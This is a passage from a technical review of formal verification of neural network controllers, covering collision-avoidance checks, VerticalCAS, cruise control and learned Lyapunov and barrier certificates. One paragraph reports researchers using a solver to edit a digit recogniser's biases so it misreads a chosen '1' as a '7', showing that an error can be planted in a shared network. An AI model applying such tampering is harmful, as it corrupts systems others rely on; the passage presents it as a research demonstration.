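The limits are monotonic, meaning that they only rise or only fall as one variable increases, so the strictest value in a cube is always at a corner. This avoids the optimisation problem that would normally have to be solved for every cube. In the invented example, take a cube in which the ownship is 5 to 6 px above the intruder, is gaining 0 to 0.1 px/s on it and has 16 to 17 seconds left. The strictest corner has the smallest lead, the slowest gain and the least time, and there the ownship must accelerate upwards at 0.11 px/s² or more. At the opposite corner, it could accelerate downwards at up to about 0.10 px/s²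 and still escape. The condition for the cube requires at least 0.11 px/s² everywhere, so a network can fail it in many states where its action is safe.

A network meets the requirement in a cube if, in every state there, it accelerates enough in one direction for the intruder to pass below or enough in the other for the intruder to pass above. The solver searches for a violation, which is a state where the network's acceleration is too weak for either. The two acceleration limits are constant within a cube, so the query adds only linear inequalities to the formula for the network. APL ran one such query for each critical cube.

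The network's formula comes from *Lantern*, JHUAPL's Python library for converting networks written in PyTorch, a common machine learning framework, into constraints for Z3, the solver the team used. In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain that Lantern encodes each layer much as in the braking example and writes hard-tanh as max(min(u, 1), −1), with one pair of if-then statements for the minimum and another for the maximum.

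Z3 had failed on all eight queries in the comparison with Reluplex, but those networks had 300 ReLUs, while this one has 32 hidden neurons. With three cases per neuron, there are still up to 3^32 combinations (about 1.9 × 10^15), though small cubes rule out many of them. For larger networks, exact arithmetic often took up most of the running time, so Lantern can shorten the weights to fewer binary digits. This produces a slightly different network, and a proof about it does not carry over to the original, but the new network can itself run as the controller.

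Papusha and colleagues also used the solver to change a network. They fixed the inputs and desired outputs for a few examples and asked Z3 for small changes to the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. The problem stays linear because the weights do not change. They demonstrated this on a digit recogniser, which had to keep its correct answers on ten images and read one particular "1" as a "7". They deliberately chose a wrong answer to show that someone could plant such an error in a network and then share it. The same procedure could correct a controller at a counterexample, but it guarantees the outcome only at the chosen states, and a cube contains infinitely many. Each example also adds another copy of the whole network to the formula.

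The cubes have three dimensions but the network has four inputs, which the slides by Genin and colleagues do not list. The grid's three variables are enough to decide whether a given acceleration is safe, because a collision depends only on the relative motion of the aircraft. The network must also change altitude as little as possible, and for that it presumably needs some information about its own aircraft's altitude or vertical speed, which relative quantities do not provide.

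If the fourth input is such a quantity, a query must allow it to take any value in its range, so that an unsat answer covers the whole cube for every value of that input. Fixing it at one value would prove much less, since the network might act differently at another. Leaving it free also makes the check stricter, because the solver may return a combination of values that never occurs in the game. If the fourth input can instead be calculated from the three grid variables, an extra equation in the query is enough.

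### Why the critical states are enough

Genin and colleagues state that the network will avoid all collisions if it meets the safety condition in every critical state. The argument is an induction over time steps, starting from a safeable or critical state. From a safeable state, every action leaves the ownship able to avoid the intruder at the next step. From a critical state, some actions would lose this ability, but the check has proved that the network does not choose them. In both cases, the next state is also safeable or critical. The encounter therefore never reaches an unsafe state, and a collision cannot happen without one.

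The starting assumption is easy to satisfy in the game, where the aircraft always start the same distance apart. In the invented example, any start with at least 20 seconds left satisfies it. The assumption is harder to justify in real airspace, where an intruder may appear late. The induction also relies on limits on the intruder's acceleration, because an intruder that could accelerate harder could force the ownship from a safeable state directly into an unsafe one.

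Julian's reachability method had to track lists of cells from one second to the next, and approximations in earlier steps could make the lists grow. The induction instead needs one query per critical cell, in any order, and the approximations in one cell do not affect the others. But the network has to pass the check in every critical cell, including those that an aircraft following its advice would never enter.

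Cells on the border between critical and unsafe states cause a problem similar to the one Julian and colleagues had at the switching point. The strictest value in such a cell comes from an unsafe state and exceeds the 0.2 px/s² available to the ownship, so no network can pass. Using smaller cells makes the layer of border cells thinner but never removes it. Leaving these cells out would create a gap in the induction. Genin and colleagues over-approximated the critical set, which suggests that they included them.

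The invented example also has an obstacle unrelated to cell size. With 20 seconds left, an ownship on course to pass just above the intruder's altitude must accelerate upward at almost 0.2 px/s², and one on course to pass just below must accelerate downward at almost the same rate. Because the network's output is continuous, somewhere between these two courses it commands almost no acceleration, which a perfect opponent could exploit. Training therefore cannot make such a network pass the check in every critical state.

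The same is probably true of APL's game, since it also has states from which the ownship can only just escape, by going either up or down. VerticalCAS avoids this difficulty because its networks score "climb" and "descend" separately, so a tiny change in the scores can switch the advice from one to the other. The affected states in APL's game form a thin layer, though, so the difficulty cannot account for most of the failures the APL team found.

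### What the APL check found

| Cubes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 23.2 million | |
| Critical | 185,000 | 0.8% of the grid |
| Proved safe | 21,400 | 11.6% of the critical cubes |
| Not proved safe | 163,600 | 88.4% of the critical cubes |
| With a real collision scenario | about 147,000 | about 90% of those not proved safe |

Checking only the critical states, 0.8% of the grid, reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 125. The ownship is not safe everywhere in the other 99.2%, which includes safeable cubes but also unsafe and fail cubes, where no network could guarantee safety. Extending the grid to more distant states would lower the 0.8% figure without making the network any safer.

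The network passed in only 11.6% of the critical cubes, so the induction fails. Each of the proofs for the 21,400 cubes still shows that the ownship has a way out one step after leaving its cube. The proofs do not show that the ownship will take that way out, because its next state may be in a cube where the network failed. Genin says that checking the critical set can guarantee safety for a large subset of the state space. With so many failures, that subset can contain only states from which the ownship, under the network's control, never enters a failing cube. Finding those states also requires a reachability analysis.

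The cubes could have failed because of the conservative limits rather than the network, so the team looked for actual collisions. In about 90% of the failed cubes, they found a scenario in which the intruder hits the ownship. Most of the failures are therefore real, and a finer grid could prove at most about 16,000 more cubes safe in full, though it might also prove parts of the others safe. Each scenario shows that a collision is possible from somewhere in the cube if the intruder tries to cause one, but not how much of the cube is dangerous or whether a normal encounter can lead there. The network may not even be at fault, because a cube on the border of the unsafe region can contain states from which the intruder can force a collision against any controller.

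The team also sampled encounters at random and found that 9.9% of them entered a critical cube, which they present as a good result. If the classification is correct, none of the other 90.1% could have ended in a collision, because the ownship could always still avoid the intruder, whatever the network did. The collision rate may be lower than 9.9%, because the network may choose a safe action in a critical cube, and an intruder may fail to exploit an unsafe one.

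This figure, unlike the others, comes from sampling, so it proves nothing about encounters outside the sample. An intruder that steers towards critical states would reach them more often than a random intruder would. Random samples had already been misleading in the tests of the fallback controller, where 500,000 ordinary encounters gave almost no sign of a weakness that caused an NMAC in 90% of the specially constructed ones.

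Genin and colleagues asked whether one can, in principle, verify that a neural network for collision avoidance is safe. They found a workable procedure for a small game, but the network they trained did not pass it. The procedure also depends on limits that someone must derive for the particular problem and that happen to be monotonic.

### A flight-tested network

In 2023, researchers applied a similar idea to a network that had already controlled a real aircraft in a flight experiment with two small planes. They used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The network had been trained with reinforcement learning to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 m from an intruder and then return it to its route. It had eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, and its output set a turn rate of up to 3° per second in either direction.

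The researchers looked for single steps from a safe state to an unsafe one. They did not follow whole flights because the general problem is undecidable for a network that controls a nonlinear system, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. They placed the intruder exactly 2,000 m away and checked whether the network could choose a turn that would bring the aircraft closer together.

If two aircraft fly at the same speed and the intruder is somewhere to the right, the distance between them shrinks when the ownship turns right by more than the angle between their headings. If they fly parallel, any right turn brings them closer. If the intruder's heading points 2° further to the right, the ownship can turn right by up to 2° before the distance starts to shrink. The exact rate at which the distance changes involves sines and cosines, but the comparison between the turn angle and the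 heading difference is linear, so Marabou can handle it.

The network can turn the aircraft by at most 3° in one second, so if the headings differ by 3° or more, it can't affect whether the distance shrinks during that second. The researchers checked only smaller differences, where the network's choice decides the outcome. These states resemble a critical set, but one defined over only the next second.

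They had to make two more adjustments to fit the solver. The output neuron used tanh, a smooth function that Marabou did not support, so they removed it and converted the limits on the turn rate into limits on tanh's input. The two sets of limits are equivalent because tanh always rises with its input. Two of the network's input distances are related through the sine of an angle, and fixing that angle in each analysis made the relation linear.

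Marabou found violations at every intruder angle that the researchers sampled between 0° and 180°. One violating state is enough to show that the network breaks the requirement, so sampling does not weaken this result. But the violations may be mild. With both aircraft at 60 m/s on parallel courses and the intruder directly to the right, a full right turn for one second leaves them approaching each other at about 3 m/s. Their separation has then dropped just below 2,000 m, and the network may still correct the turn long before any danger of a collision.

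Even if the network had passed, the check would not have proved that it keeps the aircraft apart. An aircraft can reach the 2,000 m boundary with the intruder heading straight towards it, and by then no permitted turn can stop the distance from shrinking. The check leaves out such states because the network cannot prevent the violation there, even though an earlier turn might have prevented it. APL's limits cover the whole conflict, so they also catch mistakes made many seconds before the aircraft meet. The researchers suggested working backwards from the unavoidable violations to earlier states in which the network could still have prevented them.

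They also tested the network in six typical situations, such as a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind, and it behaved unexpectedly in five of them. Near one of five test points, changing the scaled inputs by 0.02 could switch the output from a strong left turn to a right turn. The researchers think the training simulations rarely reached the boundary states or covered enough of the critical situations. They proposed using the counterexamples as extra training data or starting some training encounters in those states.

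## Deriving the partition from the safety formula, 2024

The APL team derived its acceleration limits by hand, relied on the fact that they happened to be monotonic, and divided the state space into equal cubes. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, replaces these steps with two general procedures. VerSAILLE takes a proof that certain actions are safe and derives from it the condition a network must meet. Mosaic then uses the inequalities in this condition to divide the state space into cells.

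### From permitted actions to a query

The initial proof is in differential dynamic logic (dL), a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A model in dL is a short program. It can set a variable to a given value or to an arbitrary one, test a condition and abandon the run if the condition is false, let variables change according to a differential equation, choose between two branches, and repeat a part any number of times. If α is such a program, the formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of α. A safety claim about a controller usually has the form

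start condition → [(control; motion)*] safe,

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. The claim therefore has no time limit. It also covers the moments between decisions, because a run may end at any point of the motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs of such claims, and Jeannin and colleagues used its predecessor for ACAS X.

The control part is usually a control envelope, which permits a whole set of actions in each state instead of prescribing one. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, s the speed at which the gap shrinks, and a the rate at which the rear car brakes, which is negative if it accelerates. (The paper changes its sign convention between formulas. Here a positive a always means braking.) The rear car can brake at any rate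 up to B and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. To stop approaching, it needs a distance of s²/(2B) under full braking, so the gap must satisfy

2Bp ≥ s².

Together with p > 0, this is the invariant of the proof, a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted action can break. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other a if

2B(p − sT + aT²/2) > (s − aT)²

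and if at least one of s > aT, s < 0 and s² < 2ap is true. The long inequality checks that the car will still have enough braking distance after T seconds. The second requirement matters when the car brakes so hard that it stops approaching before the T seconds are over. The gap is then smallest at some moment during the interval, and s² < 2ap ensures that it is still positive at that moment.

In the experiments, T is 0.1 and B is 100. Suppose the gap is 5 and shrinks at a speed of 25. The invariant holds because 2Bp, which is 1,000, exceeds s², which is 625. If the car does not brake now, the gap will be 2.5 at the next decision, but stopping from a speed of 25 takes a distance of 3.125, so a crash will be unavoidable. The envelope permits any braking above about 21.6.

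A tool called ModelPlex uses the envelope to derive a formula about the state and the chosen action. The formula is true only if the envelope permits that action. The solver then searches for a state in which the invariant is true but this formula is false for the network's output. If it returns unsat, the network chooses a permitted action in every state where the invariant holds. The dL proof guarantees that the invariant still holds after any permitted action, so the network's next action is also permitted, and checking single decisions is enough to prove safety for a trip of any length.

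APL's induction over critical states has the same form, but here a theorem prover has checked the step from one decision to the next. No one has to compute a critical set, because in a state where every action is permitted there is no violation for the query to find. To make the argument rigorous, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer describe the network as a dL program and prove that the program does nothing the envelope forbids. Their theorem also covers networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, but their tool, N³V, handles only ReLU.

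The proof applies only within limits on the variables, because a network may behave arbitrarily where it was not trained. In the cruise control example, the gap must stay below 100 and the relative speed between -200 and 200. The proof covers trips of any length on which these limits hold and the car in front never changes speed.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes two other uses of the ModelPlex formula that don't require analysis of the network. A monitor can test each action while the car is driving and replace a forbidden one with a fallback, much as APL's earlier controller did. If the network gives a probability for each action, a shield can select the permitted action with the highest probability. Checking the network in advance makes both unnecessary, which is useful if there is no obvious fallback or if the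 network chooses from a continuous range of actions.

### Cells that follow the constraints

Most network verifiers cannot handle such a query because they take one input region and a list of forbidden outputs, all described by linear inequalities. The queries for VerticalCAS contained up to 112 different inequalities, some of them nonlinear, in up to nine nested levels of "and" and "or".

Mosaic first computes linear bounds for each nonlinear inequality. For 2Bp ≥ s² at speeds from 0 to 100, one possible bound requires p ≥ 12.5 at speeds up to 50 and p ≥ 50 above that. Any state that meets this bound also meets the original inequality, as with APL's constants on cubes. Mosaic also computes looser bounds, which every state that meets the original inequality must meet. It keeps the original inequality in the formula alongside the bounds, so the formula still has the same solutions.

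Next, a search similar to DPLL(T) goes through the true/false combinations of the linear inequalities on the inputs. Each arithmetically possible combination describes one cell, such as all states with s ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5. Any two cells differ in the truth of at least one inequality, so they cannot overlap. The boundaries lie only where the condition on the network may change, so a large region with a uniform condition can remain a single cell.

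For each cell, Mosaic collects all the forbidden outputs into one query. Ordinary DPLL(T) would send a separate query for each combination of an input region and a kind of violation, so a verifier that computes the outputs reachable from a region would repeat the same calculation many times. For cruise control, Mosaic produced 20 queries instead of 86.

For one of the VerticalCAS networks, the method produced about 19,000 queries, while a naive expansion of the formula could produce up to 39 trillion combinations. The larger figure counts combinations that are possible when only the "and", "or" and "not" in the formula are considered, and most of them are contradictory once the arithmetic is included. Most of the reduction comes from arithmetic checks during the search, which leave about 66,700 combinations. Grouping the violations by cell reduces these to about 19,000, a further factor of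 3.5.

The verifier nnenum then checks one cell at a time, using only the linear inequalities. If it finds a violation, it also returns a region around the violation in which every ReLU stays in the same case, so the network is a single affine function there. It continues until it has listed all such regions. Finally, Z3 tests each region against the original nonlinear inequalities, with the affine function in place of the network, so the only variables left are the network's inputs.

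The braking network b(x) = ReLU(3 − x) − ReLU(1 − x) illustrates this last test. The true requirement is b·x ≥ 1, and on the cell [1, 2.5] the linear condition b ≥ 1 produced a spurious counterexample. With Mosaic, the verifier would report the gaps between 2 and 2.5 as a possible violation, and that b = 3 − x there. Z3 would then search that range for an x with (3 − x)x < 1. None exists, so the cell passes. On [2.5, 3], the requirement fails for every x above (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. A cell that ended exactly at this border would pass, whereas conservative conditions always left some safe states next to it unproved.

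The linear bounds may add false alarms but never hide a violation, and the test with Z3 removes every false alarm. For a piecewise affine network, Mosaic therefore regains completeness and reports a violation exactly when the network violates the original condition. That condition may be stricter than necessary, because an envelope can exclude actions that would have been safe.

Keeping the network out of the nonlinear part also reduces the worst-case running time. The standard method for deciding polynomial inequalities, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables. If the formula has M inequalities and the network has N ReLUs and I inputs, solving the whole problem with this method takes time of the order 2^(M + 2^(N+I)), compared with 2^(M + N + 2^I) for Mosaic. With 270 ReLUs and three inputs, the exponent falls from M + 2^273 to M + 278.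 The worst-case time is still enormous, but in practice most ReLUs have only one possible case in a given cell, so far fewer regions need testing.

### Results for VerticalCAS

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs, using the envelope and invariant from the first theorem by Jeannin and colleagues. The intruder always flew level. The check covered altitude differences up to 8,000 ft, ownship vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s in either direction, and times between 6 and 40 seconds before the horizontal conflict. Checking each network took at most five and a half hours on a laptop processor.

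| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (h) | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | none |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
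| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

For the "do not climb" network, the linear bounds alone produced spurious counterexamples, so the proof needed the final test with Z3. A method that uses only linear approximations, as the 2019 check of VerticalCAS did, could not have proved this network safe with the same bounds.

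For the six unsafe networks, the regions together contain every violating state in the range, while the 2019 check returned one point per failing slice. But the number of regions does not show how much of the state space is dangerous. No ReLU switches between active and inactive within a region, so the same dangerous area may be divided into a few large regions or thousands of small ones.

In one counterexample, the ownship is following "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" when the network switches its advisory to a descent at the same rate. An NMAC follows six seconds later. Other counterexamples may be less serious, because the first theorem does not account for the possibility that a later advisory may correct a mild one.

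The two safe results also have important exclusions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer ignored the advisory "clear of conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues had done in their first analysis, so a network that never advised anything else would pass. That advisory accounted for two thirds of the counterexamples in 2019. The table also leaves out the ninth network, which handles encounters where the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and normally decides when to issue the first real alert.

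A safe network also does not guarantee a safe encounter. The "do not climb" network may advise a descent at 1,500 ft/min, and the next decision then comes from the network for that advisory, which has 49,428 counterexample regions. The proof shows that each advisory from the first network is safe if the pilot continues to follow it, but the second network may replace it with a dangerous one. Proving the whole system safe for unlimited time would require all the networks to pass.

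When the intruder could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two safe networks. In one counterexample, the previous advisory is "do not climb", the network advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min, and an NMAC follows. These counterexamples assume that the advised vertical speed is relative to the intruder. A pilot would normally understand it as the ownship's vertical speed, and the outcome might then be different. The two interpretations are the same for a level intruder.

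### Retraining on the counterexamples

The larger of two cruise control networks had four layers of 64 ReLUs. N³V found that the network produced a forbidden action for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations from some of these states ended in a crash. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer then trained it further, starting about 13% of the training runs in the counterexample regions. After two rounds, it was safe except in a tiny area with gaps of at most 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 (approaching) and 0.1 (moving apart). They suggest a backup controller that brakes fully in this area. Since the envelope always permits full braking, the network and the backup together are safe for an unlimited time.

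Pulina and Tacchella had also retrained a network on counterexamples, but their counterexamples were single points. With complete regions, training can sample many states from every area where the network fails, and the second check shows which failures remain. The cruise controller is still only a demonstration. The paper gives no unit of length, but if lengths are in metres, a braking rate of 100 is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far more than any ordinary car can achieve.

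Finer linear bounds did not reliably speed up the check. Checking the original large network took 228 seconds without bounds on the nonlinear inequalities, 87 seconds with the coarsest bounds, 300 seconds with intermediate ones and 139 seconds with the finest. Good bounds eliminate false alarms before Z3 tests them, but they also create more cells. For the retrained network, the check was fastest with the intermediate bounds, so there seems to be no general rule for choosing the bounds.

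In another experiment, a Zeppelin had to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, its network flew 30,000 steps without a crash, and the team expected it to be safe or nearly so. The check found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulated wind was uniformly random, and the sequences of gusts that would cause a crash were so rare that none occurred in the test flight.

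### The comparison with APL's method

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer also compared N³V with the method of Genin and colleagues. They used the larger cruise control network because APL had not published the original problem's network, exact formulas or running times. They replaced the nonlinear limits with constants on boxes, as Genin and colleagues had done, and translated the network for Z3 with APL's Lantern library. N³V took 87 seconds, while Z3 had not finished after 50 hours.

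This is not a like-for-like test of the two ways of dividing the state space. The cruise control network has 256 ReLUs, while APL's has 32 hard-tanh neurons. APL's cubes were also small, which limited the number of cases in each query. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer do not report the number or size of their boxes.

The two methods also use different solvers for the network. N³V uses nnenum, which is designed for ReLU networks, while Lantern gives the whole network to the general-purpose solver Z3. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer also gave several general solvers the exact nonlinear query for the same network, without boxes. Z3 stopped without an answer after 510 seconds, and cvc5, MathSAT and dReal timed out after 12 hours. Z3 therefore failed on this network with or without the boxes, so the comparison mainly shows that a general solver does not scale to 256 ReLUs. Running nnenum on APL's boxes would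 separate the effect of the partition from that of the solver.

A direct comparison on APL's own network would be possible if APL released it. N³V accepts only ReLUs, but hard-tanh(u) equals ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1, so the network could be rewritten with 64 ReLUs. Because Mosaic is complete, it would still have the advantage of giving a definite answer for every cube that APL could not prove safe, including those where APL found no collision.

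The comparison with tools that follow a system through time has a different weakness, because N³V began with a finished proof about the envelope, while the other tools had to analyse the car's motion themselves. Of the four other tools, only NNV proved anything about cruise control. It took 711 seconds to show that 0.009% of the state space is safe for 0.1 seconds. N³V took 124 seconds to cover the full range for unlimited time. These running times leave out the human work behind N³V's proof, but that proof can be reused to check a retrained network.

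### Other traffic and imprecise actions

The cruise control proof assumes that the car in front never brakes. Prebet and colleagues removed this assumption in a model of single-lane highway driving with another car ahead or behind. The other car may accelerate or brake at any time within fixed limits, and the strength of the controlled car's own brakes may vary. They proved an envelope safe for this model and used it to check two networks trained to drive in the highway-env simulator.

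The check found many counterexamples. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator did not match the written specification the model was based on, and they tried to correct the differences. A network trained in one environment may well break rules derived from another, so such counterexamples can point to a fault in the simulator as well as in the network. The proof applies only to a car that moves as the model describes.

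Even if the model is right, the action that reaches the wheels may differ slightly from the one the verifier analysed. VerSAILLE assumes exact arithmetic, but real controllers round their numbers, and sensors and brakes have errors too. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) found that some envelopes cannot tolerate any error. Their simplest example is a robot driving towards a wall from distance p, at a speed v that may not be negative. In exact arithmetic, it is safe if p − Tv ≥ 0 at every decision. But once p is zero, the smallest unintended movement causes a collision. Stopping earlier does not help, because further errors can push the robot forward a little each time. The robot must be allowed to reverse, and the envelope must then require p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

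The cruise control envelope for continuous braking had a similar flaw. When the gap equals the braking distance, the envelope permits only full braking, and braking even slightly less makes a crash unavoidable. Teuber and colleagues modified the envelope and proved it safe with bounded errors. They then used the permitted error to generate versions of the networks that use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a limited number of binary digits and runs efficiently on small chips. For VerticalCAS, the original envelope tolerated only limited errors.

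The method still needs someone to supply an envelope and prove it safe. Jeannin and colleagues had put considerable work into doing this for ACAS X, and their published envelope was a major reason VerticalCAS could serve as a test case. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) presents a formal pipeline for producing safe envelopes with proofs in dL, which could provide the envelopes needed for other systems.

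## Learned safety certificates and the move from SMT to bounds on cells, 2019 to 2026

The cruise control proof started from a safe region that people had worked out by hand. For many systems, nobody has worked out such a region, so since 2019 researchers have trained a second neural network to describe one and then tried to prove the description correct. A function that proves safety or stability in this way is called a certificate.

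### Functions that replace trajectories

The oldest kind of certificate is the Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at an equilibrium, such as a pendulum balanced upright. Let the state x change at the rate f(x), where f already includes the controller's actions, and let the equilibrium be at x = 0. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region if V(0) = 0 and every other state in the region satisfies

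V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0.

The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V in each state variable, so V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. V is like the energy of a system with friction, which falls until the system is at rest. Both conditions concern one state at a time, so checking them doesn't require computing where the system will go.

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, use an example with two state variables:

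ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y.

The task is to find a Lyapunov function on the circle of radius 100 around the origin. The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², does not work because the system moves away from the origin at some points. At x = 3, y = 2, for example, it grows at a rate of 10. The function x² + 2,500y² does work, since it is positive and decreases along trajectories everywhere in the circle except at the origin. At x = 3, y = 2, it falls at a rate of 19,982.

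Even so, the system may leave the circle. If it starts at x = 99, y = 14, just inside the edge, x grows to about 3 million before the system returns. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) points out that the Lyapunov conditions alone do not ensure safety. The system cannot leave a set of the form V ≤ c that lies entirely within the region where the conditions hold, because V would have to rise for the system to leave. Such a set is a region of attraction. The largest one for this V is an ellipse 200 wide and only 4 high, although the conditions hold in the whole circle.

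If the system only has to avoid danger and need not settle anywhere, a barrier function is enough. In the convention of Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, a barrier function B is negative at every unsafe state, and wherever B(x) ≥ 0 it satisfies

∇B(x)·f(x) + αB(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. On the border, where B = 0, the condition means that B is not falling, so the system cannot cross into the negative part. Further inside, B may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α = 1, a value of 1 can drop to no less than 0.37 in one unit of time. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore stays there forever.

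A control barrier function requires only that some permitted control input satisfies the inequality, so it proves that a safe action exists in every state with B ≥ 0, but not that a given controller will choose it. Certifying a neural network controller requires including the controller in f, so the check involves two networks, the controller and B.

### Training against a solver

Chang and colleagues train a certificate in a loop. A program called the learner starts with a few hundred random states and adjusts V and the controller by gradient descent to minimise the average of max(0, −V) + max(0, V̇) over these states, plus V(0)². Only violations increase this loss. An SMT solver then searches the whole region for a state where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and continues. The loop ends when the solver proves that no such state exists, which also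 proves that the certificate is valid. Pulina and Tacchella had to compute the correct output for each counterexample with a simulator. Chang and colleagues don't need to, because their loss function measures how badly a state violates the conditions.

*PolarNet* (2026) describes this division between learner and solver as common to several later works. It also introduces a network built so that the gradient of V can be zero only at the equilibrium. This removes one cause of failure, since a zero gradient anywhere else would make V̇ zero and violate the condition V̇ < 0.

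In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, the neural network is the certificate. The controller is almost always a linear function, and the learner initialises it with a standard design for the linearised system. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses neural networks for both the certificate and the controller. Its verifier solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and also returns counterexamples for further training. The test systems were a pendulum and two quadrotor drone models, one moving in two dimensions and one in three.

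### Exact proofs and approximate counterexamples

Solvers such as Reluplex are of little use for such queries. V needs a gradient everywhere, so Chang and colleagues used tanh activations instead of ReLUs, and the equations of motion add sines and products. For formulas that contain the sine function, no algorithm can decide every case. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, got around this by changing the question slightly. They choose a small number δ and weaken every condition by that amount, so that f(x) ≤ 0 becomes f(x) ≤ δ. As long as all variables have bounded ranges, an algorithm can then always return one of two correct answers:

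- *unsat*: the original formula has no solution.
- *δ-sat*: the weakened formula has a solution.

The solver dReal may return either unsat or δ-sat when no state satisfies a condition but some state satisfies the condition weakened by δ. For example, no x satisfies x² + 0.005 ≤ 0, but x = 0 satisfies the weakened condition when δ = 0.01. An unsat answer is exact, so it is enough for a proof, while a δ-sat state may be spurious. Chang and colleagues add spurious counterexamples to the training data, which takes extra time but cannot make the final proof wrong. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal can also produce a logical proof of its answer for a theorem prover to check.

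Near the equilibrium, where V and V̇ are both zero, the approximation can make dReal return δ-sat even if the certificate is valid. For example, if V = x² + y² and δ = 0.01, every state within 0.1 of the origin satisfies V ≤ 0.01. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the origin. Their proof shows that a system starting in the region of attraction reaches the ball, but not that it settles at the equilibrium. The system may leave the ball again, but it stays within the smallest set V ≤ c that contains the ball.

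They describe the disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant. For most of their systems, the formula excludes states whose squared variables sum to less than 0.01, which gives a radius of 0.1. (Their pseudocode calls the 0.01 itself a radius.) A radius of 0.1 is not negligible for a two-link balancing robot, where they proved the conditions only up to a distance of 0.5.

The table gives their results. The times are presumably in seconds, since the paper does not state a unit.

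| System | State variables | Radius of the region | Learning time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 0.8 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Balancing robot with two links | 4 | 0.5 | 6,000 | 458 |
| Ducted fan in hover | 6 | not given | 1,455 | 51 |

Six state variables is more than in any of the aircraft networks so far. But for the fan and the balancing robot, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the Lyapunov conditions after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so these two results prove something a little weaker than the original conditions. The regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of the standard linear design.

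Abate and colleagues avoid both the ball and the spurious counterexamples by using only polynomials. The neurons in their network square their inputs, and their systems have polynomial equations of motion, so V and V̇ are also polynomials, and Z3 can decide such formulas exactly. The network has no constant terms, which guarantees V(0) = 0. A successful check proves that the system settles at the equilibrium itself.

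Along with each counterexample, the procedure adds 20 random states from its neighbourhood to the training data. Without these, the learner tends to fit only the counterexample itself, and the solver then returns another one nearby. In the example with the circle of radius 100, a network with two hidden neurons needed three rounds and two counterexamples.

Larger regions and deeper networks made the search much harder. For the same system, the search with two neurons took 0.06 seconds at a radius of 10 and 48 seconds at 200. At 500, it failed within the limits on time and rounds. With 50 neurons, it succeeded at 500 in 12 seconds, but with 200 neurons it took 372 seconds. Adding a second hidden layer raises the degree of the polynomial V from 2 to 4. Of five networks with two hidden layers, only one succeeded at a radius of 100, and none did at 200.

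Abate and colleagues ran the method from *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which uses the solver dReal, on four systems with two or three variables, restricted to non-negative values. It succeeded up to a radius of 1, excluding an inner ball of radius 0.1, and timed out on larger regions. Abate and colleagues' method reached radii between 100 and 1,000. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because all four systems are polynomial and dReal's advantage is that it also handles non-polynomial functions. The radii describe where the Lyapunov conditions hold, and the region of attraction may be far smaller.

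### A margin at the centre of a cell

A condition can be proved at every state without a solver. Suppose a certificate requires h(x) > 0, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance. If h is 0.1 at the centre of a cell and L is 5, then h cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.1/5 = 0.02. One evaluation at the centre therefore covers every state less than 0.02 away, so the cell can have a half-width of 0.02. The cell's outer edge, which it shares with neighbouring cells, is also covered if h at the centre is slightly above 0.1.

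If each cell is 0.04 wide, an interval from −1 to 1 needs 50 of them. Two state variables need 50², or 2,500 cells, and six need 50⁶, about 15.6 billion. At a million cell evaluations per second, checking six variables would take 4.3 hours, but checking nine would take 62 years.

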